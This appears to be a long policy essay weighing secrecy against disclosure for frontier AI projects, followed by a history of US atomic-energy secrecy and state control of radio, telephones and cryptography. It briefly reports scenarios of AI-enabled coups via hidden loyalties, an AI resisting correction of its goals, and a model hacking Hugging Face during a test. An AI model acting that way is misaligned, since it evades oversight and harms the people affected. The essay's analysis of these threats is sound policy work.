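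A security layout passes all four tests, since it stays useful to an intruder until it changes and residents have little use for it. Fire crews and inspectors need some of these details, but a company can share them privately. People can also debate a site's weaknesses in public without giving attackers instructions. Prince William County, Virginia, hosts a redacted version of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which warns that Chinese-made components could let China spy on or sabotage American data centres. Readers can judge the general argument without the most sensitive passages.

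The argument's first premise fails for water use, because the figures don't help a rival train a better model. Power use reveals a rough chip count, but satellite images already allow a similar estimate, and knowing that a competitor has 200,000 chips doesn't give a rival more chips. Neighbours need both figures to judge how the site will affect their wells and bills.

A developer could fairly object to publishing second-by-second power readings, because swings in load might reveal when a training run starts and something about how it works. A yearly total doesn't show those swings, so the utility can publish it and keep the detailed readings confidential.

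## The argument that secrecy makes AI projects less safe and less accountable

Measures that keep rivals away from a company's best model also keep out people who might notice that the model is dangerous or that someone is misusing it. Critics of secrecy worry that a few people could use very capable AI to take power, that a project with few reviewers will miss serious faults, and that foreign governments will assume the worst about a project they can't see into. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and they support different kinds of disclosure.

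### Concentrated power

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how he expects a secret project to unfold. A company builds AGI and doesn't announce it, because its leaders fear that an announcement would provoke a public backlash, speed up competitors or lead to a shutdown. The company uses the system to automate its research and build stronger systems. It does inform the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who had been involved from the start would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people then check whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously.

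*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can stop it by refusing. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them, or build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on. They could also keep exclusive access to an AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

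The argument against secrecy therefore has three premises:

1. Very capable AI would let a small group do things that used to require many willing people.
2. Secrecy would keep others from finding out in time to object.
3. Someone in the group would misuse the AI.

The first claim is a forecast about future systems. The second is true of some routes to a coup but not others. A hidden loyalty works only if nobody suitable inspects the system, but a president could replace soldiers with loyal machines in public, and openness would only give people some warning. The third claim doesn't require leaders to be malicious. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who took reckless risks, fear that they will end up on trial if they give up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

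The best reply is that overseers with security clearances could inspect AI projects. The remedies Davidson and colleagues recommend partly support this, since rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight don't require the public to see anything sensitive. But in Kokotajlo's scenario the president is in on the secret, and a president can dismiss inspectors general. Cleared overseers would be enough only if some of them answered to Congress or the courts, and if the public knew that the project existed and that the overseers had access to it. If the public didn't know this, hardly anyone would notice if the overseers lost access. This argument therefore supports publishing what a project's systems can do, but not how the company trained them.

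### Uncorrected error

Secrecy could be dangerous even if everyone in charge were honest. The builders of very capable AI will probably miss some serious faults, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who would find some of them. Kokotajlo adds that the faults may be unusually hard to correct later. He points out that SpaceX still loses rockets in test flights, though it understands them far better than anyone understands an AI model. Its engineers then fix the fault and try again. An AI with the wrong goals might try to prevent people from noticing or correcting those goals, so its builders might not get another try.

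Suppose a model has a hidden flaw and each reviewer has a 1% chance of finding it. Thirty reviewers working independently would miss it 74% of the time, but 300 would miss it only 5% of the time. Kokotajlo wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He thinks openness could multiply the brainpower devoted to checking by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

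In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers aren't independent. If all 300 run the same tests, most of them add nothing. Ten people trained differently from the company's staff may be more useful than another hundred colleagues. Access also matters, because outsiders who can't use the model may be able to criticise the company's reasoning but are unlikely to find a new fault.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they tell the public. If the gap is six months and the government's voluntary review takes one month, the company's own staff and whoever they invite may be the only reviewers for the other five.

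OpenAI took a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face during a test. This is good evidence that developers miss things, because a break-in is much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a model's goals. It is weaker evidence that publicity would have helped, because a developer has to notice an incident before it can tell the victim or the public. A disclosure deadline usually starts only when the developer notices, so under a 72-hour deadline, a victim that had noticed nothing itself could still wait ten days: seven for the developer to find out and three for it to report. Better monitoring, or an outside evaluator who could read the test logs as the test ran, would do more to shorten the first seven days. Prompt disclosure helps mainly afterwards, because other developers who run similar tests can check theirs for the same weakness.

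Defenders of secrecy can reply that attackers read disclosures too. If a researcher publishes a way around a model's safeguards, criminals with access to the model can try it that day. Software companies have long asked researchers to report flaws privately and wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing them, which gives the company time to fix them. The same approach would work for most faults in an AI model that the company still controls. The risk of misuse therefore justifies delaying disclosure of these faults, but not keeping them secret permanently.

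### Rivals' fear

Secrecy may also make a project less safe by provoking other governments. This argument assumes that a rival will learn that the project exists, won't know what it is for, will plan for the worst case, and will then do something dangerous. The first two assumptions are plausible together for a frontier data centre, because a rival can see the buildings even if their purpose is kept secret.

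The United States misjudged the Soviet Union in this way in the late 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while it had about 40. Officials classified the new estimate above top secret, so many of the analysts who had argued for the build-up couldn't immediately learn that they had been wrong. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

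Khrushchev's boast misled the Americans as much as his secrecy did, and even honest disclosure is not always believed. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the country destroyed them. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A rival therefore needs some way to check what it is told.

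A frightened rival might sabotage an AI project as well as race against it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, against any project that seems likely to give one country dominance over the rest. They call this threat "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter every country from seeking dominance. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and transparency about what goes on inside them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

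Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain with a simple game why a rival's beliefs matter so much. Two states each decide whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. If both hold back, each scores 10. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two scores, but their explanation requires this order.)

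Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. A little reassurance could therefore be enough to make a state hold back, but a state that sees only the other's guarded building might not have even that much.

The 11% threshold depends on Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. They argue that this case is unrealistic because a race could end in war, loss of control of the AI or the end of democracy in the winning country.

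They also give an example in which information changes a country's decision about whether to build a superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

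There are two good replies to the argument that secrecy makes rivals more fearful. One is that secrecy sometimes calms a race because rivals don't know there is one. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a regional race, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A data centre that draws as much power as a city would be hard to keep secret in the same way. The more serious reply is that openness reassures rivals only when a project is less threatening than it looks. If the project really is an attempt to dominate other countries, showing it to them will confirm their fears and may tell them where to strike.

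Even then, inspection can reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than most weapons, because it would need unusually large sites that states could keep separate from their military AI. But operators already train models and serve customers in the same buildings, so inspectors might have to examine what the chips are running, which is what companies and armed forces least want to show.

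### A model in which knowing more is dangerous

Teams that know more about each other don't always behave more safely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), the authors present a mathematical model in which extra knowledge often increases the risk. With two teams, it works like this:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
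- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the higher score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks that its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

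When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. Take µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each expects to win half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*). Here that equals 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

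If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the team behind will give up all its precautions to win, so the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead, again up to 1.

Suppose that the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If each also knows the other's, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the risk is 10% when each team knows only its own capability and zero when each knows both, because the leader sees that it can't be caught. Knowing each other's capabilities therefore leads teams to take more risk when they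 are close and less when they are far apart.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The column in which teams don't know even their own capabilities matters less than it did in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues could argue then that teams barely knew their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but companies now test their own models routinely. It is therefore more useful to compare the last two columns. Secrecy between the teams is safer in two rows, makes no difference in one, and is more dangerous in the last row.

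Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck. In theirs, the team with the higher score doesn't always win. Its chance of winning depends on its lead and on a number, *m*, that measures how decisive a lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m* × lead</sup>)

The "e" in this formula is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning, so cutting corners for a small lead is hardly worthwhile. With *m* = 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance. As *m* grows without limit, the team with the better score becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

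They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the two were equally risky at about *m* = 6. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would help most in the early years and could become dangerous in a close finish.

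Their historical cases fit their model reasonably well. In the missile build-up, private information caused a race against a rival that was far behind, while the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 spurred the Americans, who were close behind. But they chose the four cases to illustrate their results, so the cases aren't an independent test of the model.

Other research differs on how laggards behave. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or it isn't very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the effect its title describes in pairs of participants who raced each other. If governments and companies behave like those participants, telling a laggard that it is behind could make it more reckless,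 even when the model predicts that it will be more cautious.

These models still give little reason to keep the public uninformed. In them, "public" information means information the rivals have. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this can describe a world where spying makes secrets impossible to keep. If China already knows what an American company's best AI model can do, hiding it from Americans won't make China more careful. The models also leave out regulators, voters and outside researchers, so nobody in them can use the information to stop a reckless team or find a fault. And they cover disclosure of how capable the teams are, not of what went wrong in their safety tests.

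In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which both teams' precautions affect the risk. The risk rose, because each team bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. That version seems closer to AI in 2026, since OpenAI's model did its damage during a test, not after OpenAI had won a race.

### Layered disclosure

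The three arguments don't require a company to publish everything. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists can't get the weights. Companies would publish a safety case (a documented argument that their systems are safe enough) and let employees criticise it openly. He says he isn't very confident about the details.

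A workable version would have these layers:

| Who has access | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | The project's existence, its yearly power and water use, safety test results, the safety case and reports of incidents |
| Approved outside researchers | Monitored use of the models, without the weights |
| Inspectors | Complete test records, training methods, security plans and logs of who used the models and for what |
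| Nobody outside the project | The weights |

Combining publication, researcher access and inspection best answers the argument that secrecy leaves errors uncorrected. Anyone could challenge the published safety case, researchers could look for new faults, and inspectors could confirm that the published summary included the company's worst results. Researchers need access because published results let people check the company's conclusions but don't help them find what its tests missed. Inspectors could also withhold details of a flaw until the company had fixed it.

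Disclosure and inspection would only partly answer the argument about concentrated power. People would know about a very capable system in time to object, and inspectors could look for secret loyalties and suspicious uses. But the same small group would still hold the weights, and a president could try to remove the inspectors. As an inexpensive safeguard, the inspectors could publish a monthly statement that they still had full access, so that a missing statement would be a warning. Disclosure alone also can't stop a single group from having the only capable AI. To prevent that, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

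Layered disclosure does the least to reduce rivals' fear. A foreign government can compare a published power figure with satellite images, but it has little reason to believe a company's safety results or to trust inspectors who work for its adversary. It would need inspectors of its own or from a country it trusts. Based on Katzke and Futerman's scores, inspections could be enough to prevent a race even if they left considerable doubt.

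Capability scores are the hardest case for disclosure. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their internal models' best results once those models reach an agreed level. Publishing them could be dangerous in a close and decisive race, but he replies that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and that China will find out through spying. His reply is more convincing for China than for competing American companies, which probably know less about each other's unreleased models and might speed up if they saw that they were only a month behind. A company could instead give inspectors exact scores immediately, tell the public at the same time whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and publish the scores a few months later.

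## How atomic energy became a secret state monopoly

In the 1940s the United States chose something much closer to total secrecy than to layered disclosure. At the start of 1939, physicists discussed atomic energy in open journals. By the end of 1946, the federal government legally owned all the plutonium in the country, and the law allowed it to imprison or execute people for revealing how to make it. Nobody planned this at the outset. Control passed from scientists to research officials, then to the Army, and then to a civilian commission, for a different reason each time.

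### From the journals to the Army

Two German chemists reported in January 1939 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that this might lead to a chain reaction and a bomb, and that Germany might build one first. He asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. A World History Encyclopedia review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, calls this effort "quixotic". A French team published its results that spring anyway, and the Americans then saw little point in withholding theirs.

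Self-censorship worked better in 1940, after France had fallen and a new American paper on fission research had alarmed British scientists. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review such papers for journal editors and advise them which to delay. It had no legal power, but the editors generally followed its advice. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California, which discovered plutonium that December, sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details stayed out of print until after the war.

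Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got this wrong in 1941 and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Withholding the result may have slowed them, although the German army also thought pure graphite would cost too much. But withholding research can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

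The federal government then began to gain control of the research by funding it. The first federal grant, $6,000 in February 1940, helped pay for graphite and uranium for experiments at Columbia University, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. That summer, a new federal research committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush began paying for the work by contract, which let it impose secrecy on scientists who had until then decided for themselves whether to keep their work secret.

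By 1942 the main problem was construction. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium with far more uranium-235 than natural ore contains, and making even a few kilograms of either required enormous factories. The Army could build them, seize the land and hide the cost in a much larger war budget. Its Corps of Engineers took over the project that summer, and General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project in September. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion, over 300,000 times the first grant.

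### What Congress knew during the war

In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the Manhattan Project in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the work of the reporter Catie Edmondson.

More members of Congress knew that a secret project existed. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, described how the War Department handled them. Some of the money came from a fund Patterson supervised for "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told the appropriations subcommittees that they needed such large sums because of a project they could describe only in general terms. In February 1945 they told one subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object.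 By then about 120,000 people worked on the project, and legislators were hearing rumours from their constituents about waste and expensive housing.

Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated war spending. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his questions about the Manhattan Project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When the committee decided to visit the plutonium site near Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused to let it in. Truman learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945.

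Representative Albert Engel was more insistent, telling Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that the best scientists and companies were involved, but that he didn't know the nature of the project himself. If that was true, Patterson, who supervised part of the money, couldn't judge how well the Army was spending it either.

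Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the spending on land, roads and housing. He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the main sites. The breakdown was a sensible compromise, because Engel could check whether the Army had overpaid for houses without learning anything about bombs, but he couldn't use it to judge whether the bomb was worth $2 billion. Choosing the visitors for their discretion was also a poor way to find people who would ask awkward questions.

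Defenders of this secrecy argue that an open debate would have revealed to Germany what the Americans were building. That is a good reason not to tell all 531 legislators, but it doesn't explain why the few who did know had no staff, no access to records and no duty to report to anyone.

### The Act of 1946 and information that is "born secret"

The Army's control depended on the war, so Congress had to decide who would own the plants in peacetime. Scientists lobbied hard against a first bill that would have given military officers a large role, and Congress passed a rival bill for civilian control instead. Before passing it, Congress made its secrecy rules much stricter, partly because Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring early in 1946. Congress replaced a section called "Dissemination of Information" with one called "Control of Information", according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Atomic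 Energy Act of 1946*.

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Its main powers were sweeping:

- The commission owned every plant that could make enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private.
- It also owned all such material, and paid compensation to anyone who had held some.
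- People could still mine uranium, but needed a licence to sell or move more than a trivial amount of it.
- Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making their explosive material. The inventor had to report it to the commission.

The monopoly covered ownership, but private contractors still ran the plants. General Electric, for example, ran Hanford, the plutonium site near Pasco. The Act let the commission license civilian uses of atomic energy only if they produced no new fissionable material. Ordinary uranium reactors always produce some, so a private company couldn't own a nuclear power station.

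In another section, Congress barred the exchange of information about industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. That excluded Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. In 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb.

FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress kept the wartime controls on information under a new legal category, Restricted Data. This category covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decides is safe to publish.

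The exception reverses the usual rule that information is open until an official classifies it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until an official releases it, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Suppose an engineer who has never worked for the government thinks of a better trigger for a bomb and sketches it on an envelope. Under the definition, her sketch is Restricted Data before any official has heard of it. Drawing it isn't a crime, because the Act punishes disclosing such data with intent to harm the United States, or with reason to believe that the data will be used to harm it or help a foreign country. But she needs permission to publish safely, and the government may not want to tell her which parts of the drawing are right.

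The government has seldom used this power against privately generated information. The most recent case was in 2001, according to FAS.

### The magazine case

The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine decided to publish it anyway, the government sued.

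Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that under this theory the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked. The government even argued that facts from public sources could become restricted again if someone combined them in a dangerous way.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren ruled on 26 March that the magazine could not publish the article. He found that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. His main argument, which he called the "disparity of risk", was that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which a later court could put right, while wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war.

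This argument would justify censoring almost anything if the imagined harm were large enough. Warren himself thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. His better argument was that people could debate nuclear policy without knowing the technical details. But Morland and his editor wanted to show that the secrecy didn't work, and the details were their evidence.

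Their evidence soon improved with the discovery that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had stood for years on the open library shelves at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, because someone had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the three concepts that the government considered the essential secret. In June, Warren still kept the injunction in place, in a published opinion that named the three concepts. He couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, and he held that the mistake hadn't legally made them public.

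Other newspapers printed the information that September. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The rule had delayed a law-abiding magazine for about six months but had not restrained anyone who had used the library. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which would have been useful to a foreign weapons designer. No higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

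### Congress's committee and the return of private industry

The 1946 Act also dealt with Engel's complaint that Congress couldn't find anything out. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used for its intelligence committees. The committee could subpoena witnesses and hire experts, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it.

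On paper, this was exceptionally strong delegated oversight, but Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's *Government of the Atom* (1963) describes a committee that used its power largely to promote atomic energy. It pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, often urged the commission to build reactors faster, and backed a 1957 law that limited what the industry had to pay after an accident.

The way Congress set up the committee made this likely. Legislators from states with atomic plants and laboratories had the most reason to join, and several did, including Henry Jackson of Washington and Clinton Anderson of New Mexico. Most other legislators couldn't see the secret information they would have needed to disagree. No other committee handled the same bills, so nobody else in Congress had both the knowledge and the standing to oppose this one. The committee did make the commission answer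 to elected politicians, which the Army had mostly avoided, but it was much less likely to ask whether the country was building too many reactors or building them too near cities.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, after most of the reasons for it had weakened. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs, so the secret was no longer exclusively American. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and the government feared that other countries would sell them first. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* declared that atomic energy could serve peaceful as well as military purposes. It let companies own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions.

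It was only a partial return. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, and the Restricted Data category remained, with a slightly different definition. The commission now had to both promote and regulate the new industry. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because those duties conflicted, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

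### Spies and a deliberate disclosure

Secrecy failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, the country it mattered most to keep out. In 1944 the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing designs to the Soviets, and another physicist at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, soon did the same. Yet the Manhattan Project's own historians believed in 1944 that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information, according to a newly declassified page discussed in Aftergood (2014), *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb well before Truman did. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.

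Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without them, it would still have had good physicists and known that a bomb was possible, and its desperate search for uranium would still have slowed it down. Secrecy worked better against Germany and Japan, which never learned much about the project, though Germany had no large bomb programme that could have used the information.

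Groves himself arranged the largest disclosure. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics and named the methods the project had used, but left out most of the chemistry, the engineering and the design of the bomb. It gave citizens a basis for debate. It also made the remaining secrets easier to keep, because thousands of scientists now knew they could discuss anything in the report and nothing beyond it.

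Critics objected that the Smyth Report revealed which methods worked and so saved other countries from trying the ones that didn't. The harm was real, but it was small in the Soviet case because Fuchs had already supplied better information.

A government committee that set out rules for declassification in November 1945 took secrecy to be temporary. According to Physics Today in 1950, the committee acknowledged that releasing nearly everything at once might seem best for the national welfare. It expected disclosure to benefit the country in the long run, by which it meant years rather than decades. Much of the information stayed secret for far longer. Wellerstein's book traces a system that began with scientists' voluntary silence and became "increasingly expansive" after the war, in the words of Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who reviewed the book.

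### The Hanford release and the radiation experiments

In the early hours of 3 December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas over the surrounding farms. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. To release enough gas, the operators dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and switched off equipment that normally removed about 90% of the radioactive iodine.

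The *ACHRE Report* (1995), which President Clinton commissioned from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, gives the best account of the "Green Run" at Hanford. About 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, almost certainly the most in a single day in the site's history. Bad weather kept the gas over the area for several days. Some readings on plants were 400 times the long-term limit then used to protect livestock.

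The committee concluded that the effects on public health were quite limited. Mark Goodman, a member of its staff, attributes this largely to luck. Nobody yet knew that people take in most of the radioactive iodine by drinking milk, and the cows were not grazing only because it was winter. The committee also found little sign that the Green Run had any benefit. A 1952 report on how to detect foreign plutonium plants mentions it only in a list of one instrument's past uses.

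Officials had a sound reason to hide the purpose of the test, since the Soviet Union might have learned to hide its emissions. But the committee distinguishes hiding a test's purpose from hiding its risk to people. The government often warned the public before bomb tests without revealing how the bombs worked. The committee didn't feel able to judge whether a similar warning was possible at Hanford. At the least, officials could have told residents about the test once the risk had passed and the methods were out of date, long before 1986.

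The desire to protect security was sometimes hard to separate from the desire to avoid embarrassment. In 1954 Hanford's manager thought contamination might require closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Staff worried about public relations, but also that the contamination figures would reveal how much plutonium the site produced. A data centre's power use can similarly reveal how many chips it has. Hanford published no figures and gave no warning for many years.

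In other cases officials kept information secret without any security reason. From 1945 to 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, because the safety limits for workers were based on animal tests. Most of the patients apparently didn't know they were part of an experiment. Goodman writes that the committee found no evidence that the plutonium had made any of them ill, but that officials classified a draft paper on the results solely because it might lead to lawsuits. In an April 1947 memo, the commission ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). The commission's insurance branch then got a formal say in what to declassify.

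| What officials hid | Main reasons on record | When the public could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The plutonium injections, 1945–47 | Lawsuits and bad publicity | A key report was open to requests from 1971; wide attention came in 1993 |
| The Green Run, 1949 | Methods for detecting Soviet plants | The release in 1986, its purpose in 1993 |
| Tests of radiological weapons in Utah, 1949–52 | Fear of public alarm | 1994 |

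These were not typical of the government's radiation research. Most of the nearly 4,000 experiments it sponsored between 1944 and 1974 used very low doses of radioactive tracers, according to *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996), the book edition of the committee's report. Many appeared in medical journals.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the commission publicly claimed to limit secrecy to national security while privately using it to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. When information is secret by default, officials can hide something embarrassing by doing nothing. The committee judged that the radiation probably did less harm than the secrecy and later dishonesty, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). That comparison is hard to test, but residents near Hanford told the committee that they no longer believed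 the government about the risks, even when it said a risk was small.

### Why a monopoly was possible

The government could keep a monopoly on atomic energy because the essential material was scarce. Much of the uranium for the wartime bombs came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, and turning ore into bomb material took plants too large to build unnoticed. An agency that controlled the ore and a few sites could therefore control all the work that depended on them. Knowledge could not be controlled this way, because someone like the physicist Klaus Fuchs could pass it to the Soviet Union without taking any material the Army would miss.

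Until power reactors looked practical, the monopoly also denied ordinary businesses very little, because hardly anyone except the armed forces wanted plutonium in large quantities.

Wartime powers let the Army act before anyone could object. It seized land in Tennessee, had priority for scarce materials and workers, and relied on newspapers to follow the government's censorship code. These powers explain how the Army built the plants, but it was a year after the war ended that Congress voted to keep the plants under government ownership.

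That vote was easier because there was no private industry to take over. Before the war, people used uranium mainly to colour glass and pottery. The government had paid for the large plants itself, so Congress didn't have to buy out private owners or face their lobbyists. DuPont built Hanford for a fee of one dollar and left in 1946. By 1954, companies wanted to build reactors and utilities might buy them, and Congress began to open the industry to private firms.

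## How radio, telephones and cryptography came under state control

Unlike atomic energy, radio and telephones already had private owners when the United States took them over during the First World War. By the 1970s, researchers outside the government were working on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. These owners and researchers could object, and some went to court.

| Technology | What triggered control | Legal tool | How long it lasted | Who contested it |
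|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Neutrality in 1914, then war | Executive orders and a 1912 radio law | April 1917 to March 1920 for commercial stations | The Marconi company, in court and before Congress |
| Telephones | War, and fear of a telegraph strike | A joint resolution of Congress | One year from 31 July 1918 | State governments, in court |
| Cryptography: patents | Inventions by outsiders in the 1970s | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Months in the best-known cases; the law is still in force | The inventors, mainly through the press |
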